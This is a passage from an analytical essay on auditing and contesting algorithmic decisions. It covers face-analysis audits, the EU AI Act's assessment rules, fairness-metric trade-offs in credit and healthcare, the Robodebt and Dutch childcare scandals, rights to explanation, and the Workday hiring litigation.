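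A valid proof would weaken the usual argument that trade secrets prevent scrutiny, because the company could keep its model private and still be held to the tested version. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it cannot show that the inputs were accurate, that the auditor's test was demanding or that the target was reasonable. The employer would still set the cut-off and decide when staff may override the score, unless the proof covered those steps.

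### The audits of face analysis software

The clearest success of outside auditing involved software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which anybody could buy and query online. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to include both darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to one in three darker-skinned women.

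Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published their results. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of those companies' systems and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
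|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved substantially within months, and Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, did worse than any of them. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, since general progress in the technology should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. But the companies differed in other ways, and nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. The second audit also reused the original set of photographs, and the composition of that set was public by then, so the gains on other pictures may have been smaller.

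The companies controlled almost nothing about this evaluation. The researchers chose the products, photographs, groups and metric, and published the results without needing permission. They could also query the products directly and easily determine the correct answer for each photograph. Auditors of hiring software usually lack both advantages, because an applicant cannot send a thousand invented people through an employer's system and nobody knows how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

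The audits did not settle whether companies should sell such software at all. Microsoft had made its software far more accurate at inferring sex from faces, but in 2022 it announced that it would withdraw this feature, along with others that inferred several other attributes.

### Who assesses systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places the main duty on the provider, usually the vendor. This avoids one of New York's problems, because the company that must demonstrate compliance also holds the model and its records. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

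For systems used in hiring, credit and welfare, the provider carries out the EU conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. No outsider has to test anything first, and the draft standard on bias also lets the provider choose the metric.

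The main uses that require an outside assessor, called a notified body, are biometric identification and similar uses, if the provider has not fully applied the official standards, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside certification. National authorities must approve notified bodies, whereas New York does not require such approval for its auditors. But the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body.

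The Act's preamble explains this limited role by noting that existing certifiers have experience with product safety and that other uses of AI carry different kinds of risk. It calls the limit appropriate at least in an initial phase. The concern about expertise is reasonable, and New York's experience shows that requiring outside audits before there are standards for auditors can produce very poor audits. But the Act sets no date for ending the initial phase.

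Providers have less freedom than New York employers to exempt themselves. A provider may conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, and software that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics nearly always profiles them.

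National market surveillance authorities can check a provider's work after the system is on sale. They can demand the documentation and the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. In principle, they therefore have all three levels of access, much more than any New York auditor can demand. They can also investigate without waiting for a complaint, although New York's department was also free to look for violations and rarely did.

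None of this yet applies to high-risk systems. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring tool on the market before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged.

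## Who bears the errors and the cost of correcting them

An independent auditor with full access to a system can determine how often it wrongly flags people in each group. But that rate treats all wrongful flags as equal, even though one person may lose an afternoon and another may lose their home.

### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Suppose a benefits office uses software to pick claims for investigation, and stops payment on them until the investigation ends. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who are entitled to their benefit. The software wrongly flags 50 people in each group, a false positive rate of 5%. People in A have savings, and for them the stop means a week's delay that costs about £20 in phone calls and overdraft interest. People in B have no savings, so they miss the rent. They lose an average of £900 to late fees, loan interest and, for some, a forced move.

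The expected harm to an entitled person is the chance of a wrongful flag multiplied by its average cost:

$$\text{A: } 0.05 \times £20 = £1 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.05 \times £900 = £45$$

An auditor who compared false positive rates would find no difference between the groups. To bring B's expected loss down to £1 by changing only the model, the office would have to cut B's false positive rate to about 0.1%, and any realistic model would then miss most of the claims that deserve investigation. The office could get much the same result by continuing to pay claimants until the investigation ends. It would lose some money to claimants who turn out not to be entitled, so part of the cost of its errors would move from claimants to the public budget.

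Amsterdam's choice of equal false positive shares has the same weakness, because it spreads the burden evenly only if an investigation is about equally hard on everyone.

### Levelling down

A fairness metric that compares two groups improves when the worse-treated group does better or when the better-treated group does worse. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second case levelling down when it does not help the worse-treated group.

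Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow their argument. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop the disease.

| | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, Black patients | Gap | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
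| More Black patients flagged | 80 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Gap closed by levelling down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Gap closed by levelling up | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The hospital begins by flagging more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches ten more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. It could then close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, which would satisfy the metric exactly but leave the system missing as many cancers in total as it did at the start.

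Developers can make a system worse for one group without intending to. Equal true positive rates can mean that the system catches 90% of cancers in both groups or 10% in both, so developers need another criterion, and they usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the metric. Changing the model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate solution often raises one group's true positive rate a little and lowers the other's. Raising the worse-treated group's rate to the other group's original level would require changing more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy further.

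Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. On the German Credit data, IBM's reweighting method raised women's results and lowered men's. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most methods reduced the gap between groups by catching fewer true cases in every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses because they usually report only the gap, not each group's rate.

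One proposed alternative is to set a minimum for every group, such as a rule that the system must catch at least 80% of cancers in each group. A developer can meet the minimum by adjusting each group's threshold separately, and making the better-treated group worse off doesn't help. In a test on US census data, raising the minimum selection rate increased the disadvantaged group's rate until it matched the other group's, then increased both together. Overall accuracy fell. Somebody still has to decide what the minimum should be and how many false alarms are acceptable.

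The objection to levelling down is weaker where places are limited. If the hospital can scan only 300 people, extra scans for Black patients mean fewer for white patients, so some of the white patients' loss benefits Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that lowering an advantaged group can be justified for scarce goods, such as college sports budgets that have long favoured men. But they argue that fairness methods seldom account for how much there is to distribute, so a developer who uses one has not shown that the loss was necessary.

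Levelling up also assumes that a favourable decision benefits the person who receives it. Scanning more people detects more cancers, but a loan can leave a borrower worse off.

### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

A borrower who repays usually ends up with a higher credit score, and one who defaults with a lower score. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's average score when a bank has to satisfy a fairness metric. In their model, the change is

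$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in a borrower's score. People the bank refuses keep their scores.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, it expects a profit only if that chance is above 80%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's threshold is the higher of the two, because a lender risks the whole sum to earn the interest.

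In the disadvantaged group, A, 200 of every 1,000 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Loans per 1,000 people in A | Change in A's average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | +7 | What the bank would choose for profit |
| 400 | +9.5 | The best result for A |
| 500 | +7 | No better than the bank's own choice |
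| 780 | 0 | Gains and losses cancel out |
| 900 | −3 | A is worse off than with no loans at all |

A fairness rule therefore helps group A if it raises lending to between 200 and 500 loans. Above 500, A does worse than it would under a bank that sought only profit, and above 780 its average score falls.

The outcome depends partly on each group's share of applicants. In group B, 900 of every 1,000 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 100 have a 50% chance, so the bank would lend to 90% of B. A regulator then requires equal approval rates. If A makes up a tenth of all applicants, the bank loses less by lending to 90% of A than by turning away good customers in B, and A's average score falls by 3 points. If A makes up half the applicants, the cheapest way to comply is to lend to 40% of each group. A's average score then rises by 9.5 points, but B's approval rate drops from 90% to 40%, so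 the bank refuses many creditworthy people in B.

Changing the metric does not reliably solve the problem. The regulator could instead require equal approval rates among people who would repay, which means equal false positive rates when a refusal counts as the positive. If A made up a tenth of applicants, the bank would then lend to about 927 of every 1,000 people in A, and their average score would fall by 3.7 points. Liu and colleagues prove that either metric can cause improvement, stagnation or decline, and that each can do harm where the other helps. Equalising approval rates among people who would repay can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, if the bank was already approving a larger share of such people in that group than in the other.

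The paper also finds that fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates how well people in A repay. The bank then lends them too little, and a rule that increases lending corrects part of the mistake. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a low approval rate reflects real risk or poor data.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation using American credit scores from 2003, and the results matched its predictions. The simulation assumed how scores respond to loans, so it does not show what happens to a real bank's customers under such a rule. The model also covers only one round of lending and ignores the harm of being refused, such as having to use a more expensive lender. Including that harm would strengthen the case for lending more.

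If the bank can predict how loans affect borrowers, it can aim for their benefit directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would make 400 loans per 1,000 people in A and give up half its profit from that group. Later researchers have developed ways to learn such policies from data. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes methods that estimate the effects of decisions from what later happens to people and adjust the model accordingly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a way to limit the later harm a model may cause, and developers can combine these limits with ordinary fairness metrics. Both approaches require somebody to follow people after the decision, which is not part of a bias audit of past selections.

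### Unequal recourse

Recourse is a practical way for a person to obtain a different outcome. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change, but it may not give everyone recourse, because the same change can be easy for one person and nearly impossible for another.

Suppose a bank tells two refused applicants to reduce their card balances by £2,000. One has £400 left each month after bills and interest, so needs five months. The other has £50 left, so needs 40 months. The explanations are equally accurate, and a method that measures change in pounds rates the two reductions as equally demanding. By the time the second applicant has paid off the £2,000, the bank may have retrained its model and moved the approval threshold.

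An auditor could compare how long people in each group would need to make the recommended changes. That would require data on household budgets as well as on the model, and time is not a meaningful measure for some changes. For example, a carer who cannot work more hours will not get a higher income by waiting. The bank could also reduce the burden itself by offering a smaller loan or accepting rent payment records as evidence.

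People face a similar burden when the decision was wrong and they only need to prove it. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an organisation can cut its own administrative costs by leaving investigation, paperwork and appeals to applicants. They want auditors to include this work when they assess a system's performance. In Australia, a government department left it to hundreds of thousands of people to disprove its calculations.

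### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients had reported. The tax office held only totals reported by employers, usually for the year. The system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

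Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the scheme, worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then left the job to study and claimed a student benefit. The table shows an example of a student with a similar year. The dollar figures are invented, and the benefit rule is simplified so that each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (studying) |
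|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$400 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$400 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$300 |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging moves half of her wages into months when she earned none, and produces a debt of 13 × A$300, or A$3,900. The department could automatically add a 10% penalty, which would bring the debt to A$4,290.

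Income averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes. But *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, reports an analysis for the public inquiry into the scheme, which found that about 5% or fewer of the people with earnings on the main unemployment, youth and student benefits had stable incomes over the year. Among those whose incomes varied, more than 90% had periods when their income was over A$100 a fortnight above or below their average.

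The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Its officers had previously examined each file and asked employers for information before deciding that a debt existed. According to the inquiry's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the new process gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or the department did not accept their evidence, it averaged the income and demanded repayment. Someone with an orderly file of old payslips could disprove a false debt in an evening, but someone who had moved house several times, or whose employer had closed, might never manage it.

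Before the full launch, the department had pilot results which implied that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Officials continued because they measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to a demand, and the settlement covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness as a result of such a death.

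The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. It paid about A$112 million under an earlier settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the new sum, which works out at roughly A$3,500 each after the litigation funder's commission. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose an individual assessment instead of a fixed payment can expect the first payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The scheme was meant to save public money, but The New Daily puts its total cost to the government, and so to taxpayers, at more than A$2.4 billion.

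An official could have explained the calculation in a sentence: we divided your yearly income by 26 and assumed you earned that amount every fortnight. Amato told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that the mistake in her case was obvious. A clearer letter would have helped others see the errors in theirs, and the commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. But recipients who understood the error still had to find the payslips.

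The more damaging secrecy was about whether the scheme was lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be a lawful way to calculate benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers. It also found that another official misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and judged it lawful. An explanation of the arithmetic would not have revealed the lawyers' warning or the officials' conduct.

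An auditor who compared error rates by sex or ethnicity could also have missed the main fault, because the scheme harmed people with irregular incomes in every group. Comparing people with steady and irregular earnings would have revealed it, but auditors have no particular reason under discrimination law to make that comparison.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that made Amsterdam's officials cautious involved a risk model as well as a harsh rule. The Dutch tax authority used the model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with high scores. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority had discriminated by including whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator in the model.

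A high score led to a financial loss only when officials acted on it. They demanded documents, stopped payments and treated minor mistakes as signs of fraud. The tax authority also interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

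Families bore the errors first, and Buszydlik and colleagues write that the accusations drove many of them into poverty or deeper into it. The state later promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, which moved part of the cost to taxpayers but could not undo the years spent in debt. Buszydlik and colleagues also observe that staff could in theory have filtered out the model's bad predictions, but did not.

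### Harm from the model and harm from the policy

A hypothetical version of the Dutch case shows how much of the harm comes from each source. Suppose the model selects 5% of Dutch families and 10% of otherwise identical non-Dutch families for a check, and staff find a small paperwork error in 30% of the files they open. The average benefit is €10,000 a year, and the error affects €500 of it. Multiplying these figures gives the expected loss per applicant family.

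| | Family repays only the €500 | Family repays the full €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch families (5% checked) | €7.50 | €150 |
| Non-Dutch families (10% checked) | €15 | €300 |

If the tax authority removed the model's bias and kept the all-or-nothing rule, non-Dutch families would lose €150 instead of €300. If it kept the biased model and reclaimed only the disputed amount, they would lose €15. Changing the repayment rule reduces the loss far more, but it leaves non-Dutch families twice as likely to be checked, which would still be discrimination. A fairness metric detects this bias but gives the same result under either rule, because the rule doesn't affect how often families are checked.

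Robodebt is harder to divide in this way. It had no learned model, and officials chose the averaging rule. The department had used averaging before 2015, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was accurate. Averaging did much less damage when staff had to speak to the recipient first.

Software still mattered because it removed a practical limit on how many demands the department could issue. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each year of records. The first stage of Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many as staff would have reviewed at the earlier rate.

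## Contesting a decision and penalising the decision-maker

The last premise in the case for the tools is that their findings reach someone who can overturn decisions, repair the harm and penalise the decision-maker. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she must get through several steps before anyone does any of this, and explanations and fairness metrics help with some of them.

| Step | Use of an explanation | Use of a fairness metric |
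|---|---|---|
| Learning that software decided | None, because she doesn't yet know to ask for one | None |
| Getting reasons | Lists factors that she can check | None, because it compares groups |
| Reaching someone with authority | Gives her something specific to dispute | May persuade a regulator to investigate |
| Proving error or discrimination | Can expose a false fact about her, but is weak evidence on discrimination | Can reveal a disparity that no single case would show |
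| Obtaining a remedy | None, unless somebody must act on it | Can support a claim by many people at once |

### Learning that software decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making, but they often do so in a long privacy notice. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that most people discover such a decision through Article 15, which lets them ask an organisation how it uses their data. This helps only people who already suspect a model was involved, and an applicant who thinks a loan officer turned her down has no reason to ask.

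Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

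A bank avoids Article 22 if a member of staff genuinely decides. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the person's involvement must be meaningful, not "a token review". The applicant cannot see how long anyone spent on her file, so she may not know whether she has rights under Article 22.

The European Commission has proposed loosening this rule. Article 22 would no longer be treated as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states left the change out. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

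Since 5 February 2026, the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to notify people before using software for significant decisions and, with exceptions, to let them opt out.

### Getting reasons

Article 15 also entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Companies and lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her too great a risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not explain the assessment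 properly, citing trade secrets.

The court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

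The ruling helps applicants because a company can no longer end the discussion by citing trade secrets. It also gives explanation methods a legal use. But a refusal usually has several accurate counterfactuals, and the ruling does not settle which one the company has to give.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, if the decision significantly affects the person and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, it applies even if the software didn't decide alone, so a bank cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It applies only where EU law does not already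 provide the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a person refused a loan today may get little from it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify lending systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and a bank can argue that no lending system is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already exists.

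The bank has the stronger argument, because the exemption for older systems whose design stays the same also covers this right. An applicant might therefore never gain the right against a private bank that keeps using an old model. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the new dates but doesn't discuss how they affect Article 86. Courts may have to settle the question.

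American borrowers have an older and more concrete right. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell her how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The implementing regulation bars the lender from answering only that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Because the duty to give reasons is in the statute, a regulator cannot abolish it by withdrawing guidance. But the Act does not require the lender to reconsider, and it gives her no general right to have a person review the decision.

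If the refusal relied on a credit report, a separate law lets her get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. In a 2013 study for the US Congress, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About one in five had a report corrected after a dispute, 13% saw a change in their credit score, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Those people could contest the data successfully without knowing how any scoring model worked.

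### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Most experiments on this question measure whether people think a decision was fair, which is easier to study than whether they can overturn it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people an imaginary loan decision, varying whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether she could contest the result.

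Explanations made participants think the applicant was better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. The participants had not been refused a loan themselves, and the experiment did not test whether they could find a mistake. Still, the results suggest that people do not treat an explanation as a substitute for a way to appeal.

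An explanation that makes a decision look fairer can discourage a justified complaint. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to judge loan cases with help from biased models. Explanations helped participants notice the bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used another input as a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic worked better. A refused applicant would rarely have that information, because it comes from data about other people.

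More detail does not necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that these participants had too much information to take in.

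Evidence about real behaviour is scarcer. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 Americans who had student loans. Borrowers reminded to check their credit score were slightly less likely to fall behind on payments, and their scores rose a little. These borrowers saw a score and some general factors behind it, and no lender had just refused them, so the study supports explanations only indirectly.

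Together with the credit report study, it suggests that reasons are most useful when they point to something a person can check or change. "You missed a payment in March" lets her look for the bank statement. Being told that her spending pattern contributed 12% to her risk gives her nothing comparable to do, even if the calculation accurately reflects the model.

### Reaching someone with authority

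An applicant who disputes a decision needs a person who can change it. Many policies provide for one, and organisations often cite that provision to defend the original decision, claiming that a human checked it.

A reviewer may have very little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account.

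Reviewers who have more time may still follow the software. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the system favoured one race, they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. The participants were in an online study and weren't hiring anyone, so professional recruiters might behave differently. But an employer that relies on its staff to correct a biased tool should have evidence that they do.

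Overriding the software can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and racial fairness.

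In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

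A nominal reviewer can also protect the organisation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), arguing that blaming the nearest human operator shields the technology and the company behind it. For example, if a loan officer must approve 200 recommendations a day and one refusal turns out to be discriminatory, her signature is on it, while the managers who set her quota are harder to identify.

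The reply to these criticisms is that reviewers do better when they have time, information and authority. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a model scores the risk to children in calls to a child welfare hotline. For a period, a technical fault made the system show staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not have to rely on the score alone, because they also had information from the call and from county records.

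A later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), compared actual decisions with those the model would have made by itself. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points under the model alone, but was 9 points after staff had decided. A smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right, but in both studies staff changed the model's results instead of approving its recommendations automatically.

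These findings fit the wider evidence reasonably well. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she knows something the software doesn't.

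For this reason, it is better to have reviewers hear complaints than approve every case in advance. An applicant can give the reviewer information the model never had, such as a missing document or an explanation of an unusual income. There is some evidence from American health insurance that such reviews can succeed. According to the health research organisation KFF, private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7% of the refusals, but insurers partly or fully reversed their decision in 81.7% of those appeals.

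Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed about 117 and won about 96 of those appeals, while 883 refusals stood unchallenged. Some of these refusals involved no software, and people probably appealed when they had a strong case, so appeals against the other 883 would have succeeded less often. Even so, many mistakes stand when so few people use their right to appeal, and an insurer can afford to reverse nearly every appeal it receives.

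### The party that must answer may lack the evidence

Even a conscientious reviewer at the bank cannot explain a score bought from a vendor, and the vendor can say that it only supplied the score and did not refuse anyone.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, about a score that had contributed to a bank's refusal to lend to her. SCHUFA gave her the score and some general information, but claimed that its exact method was a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions. If the court had accepted that only the bank made a decision, the woman would have had rights only against the bank, which did not have the information she wanted.

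The ruling allows an applicant to approach the company that holds the evidence. She must still show how heavily the bank relied on the score, and the bank's records are the best evidence of that. Article 86 of the AI Act creates the opposite difficulty because it gives her a right to an explanation from the deployer, who may have to get the information from the vendor. A deployer can reduce the problem by buying a system only if the contract gives it access to the necessary records, but a small employer may have too little bargaining power to insist on this.

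An American court has applied the law to a vendor by a different route. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

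Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it, because its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which employers traditionally do themselves. Lin accepted that a vendor would not be liable if its tool merely carried out an employer's instructions. She rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

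In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people aged 40 or over could join if Workday's system had denied them a recommendation since September 2020. Workday had stated that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, and it objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to avoid notifying those affected. In July she extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that used it.

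Workday denies that its products discriminate, and these rulings did not decide whether they do. The rulings do show that a court can supplement the technical tools by ordering a company to hand over records that no applicant could obtain alone.

### Disparity statistics as legal evidence

Mobley's case relies on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Title VII, the main US law against race and sex discrimination in employment, sets out three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

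A fairness metric can therefore force an employer to justify its software. However, a court will also want to know whether the disparity could be due to chance. A common test divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their respective numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 1977, courts have often treated a result above about 2 as evidence that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

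Suppose software selects 50% of men and 42% of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, the *z*-score for the difference is 1.1, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, it is 3.6. The impact ratio is 0.84 in both cases, above the four-fifths guideline, but the larger employer would have much more difficulty defending its result. Someone suing over one small employer's decisions may never have enough data, which makes the vendor's pooled records valuable as evidence. However, pooling can also hide a single bad employer in New York's published audits.

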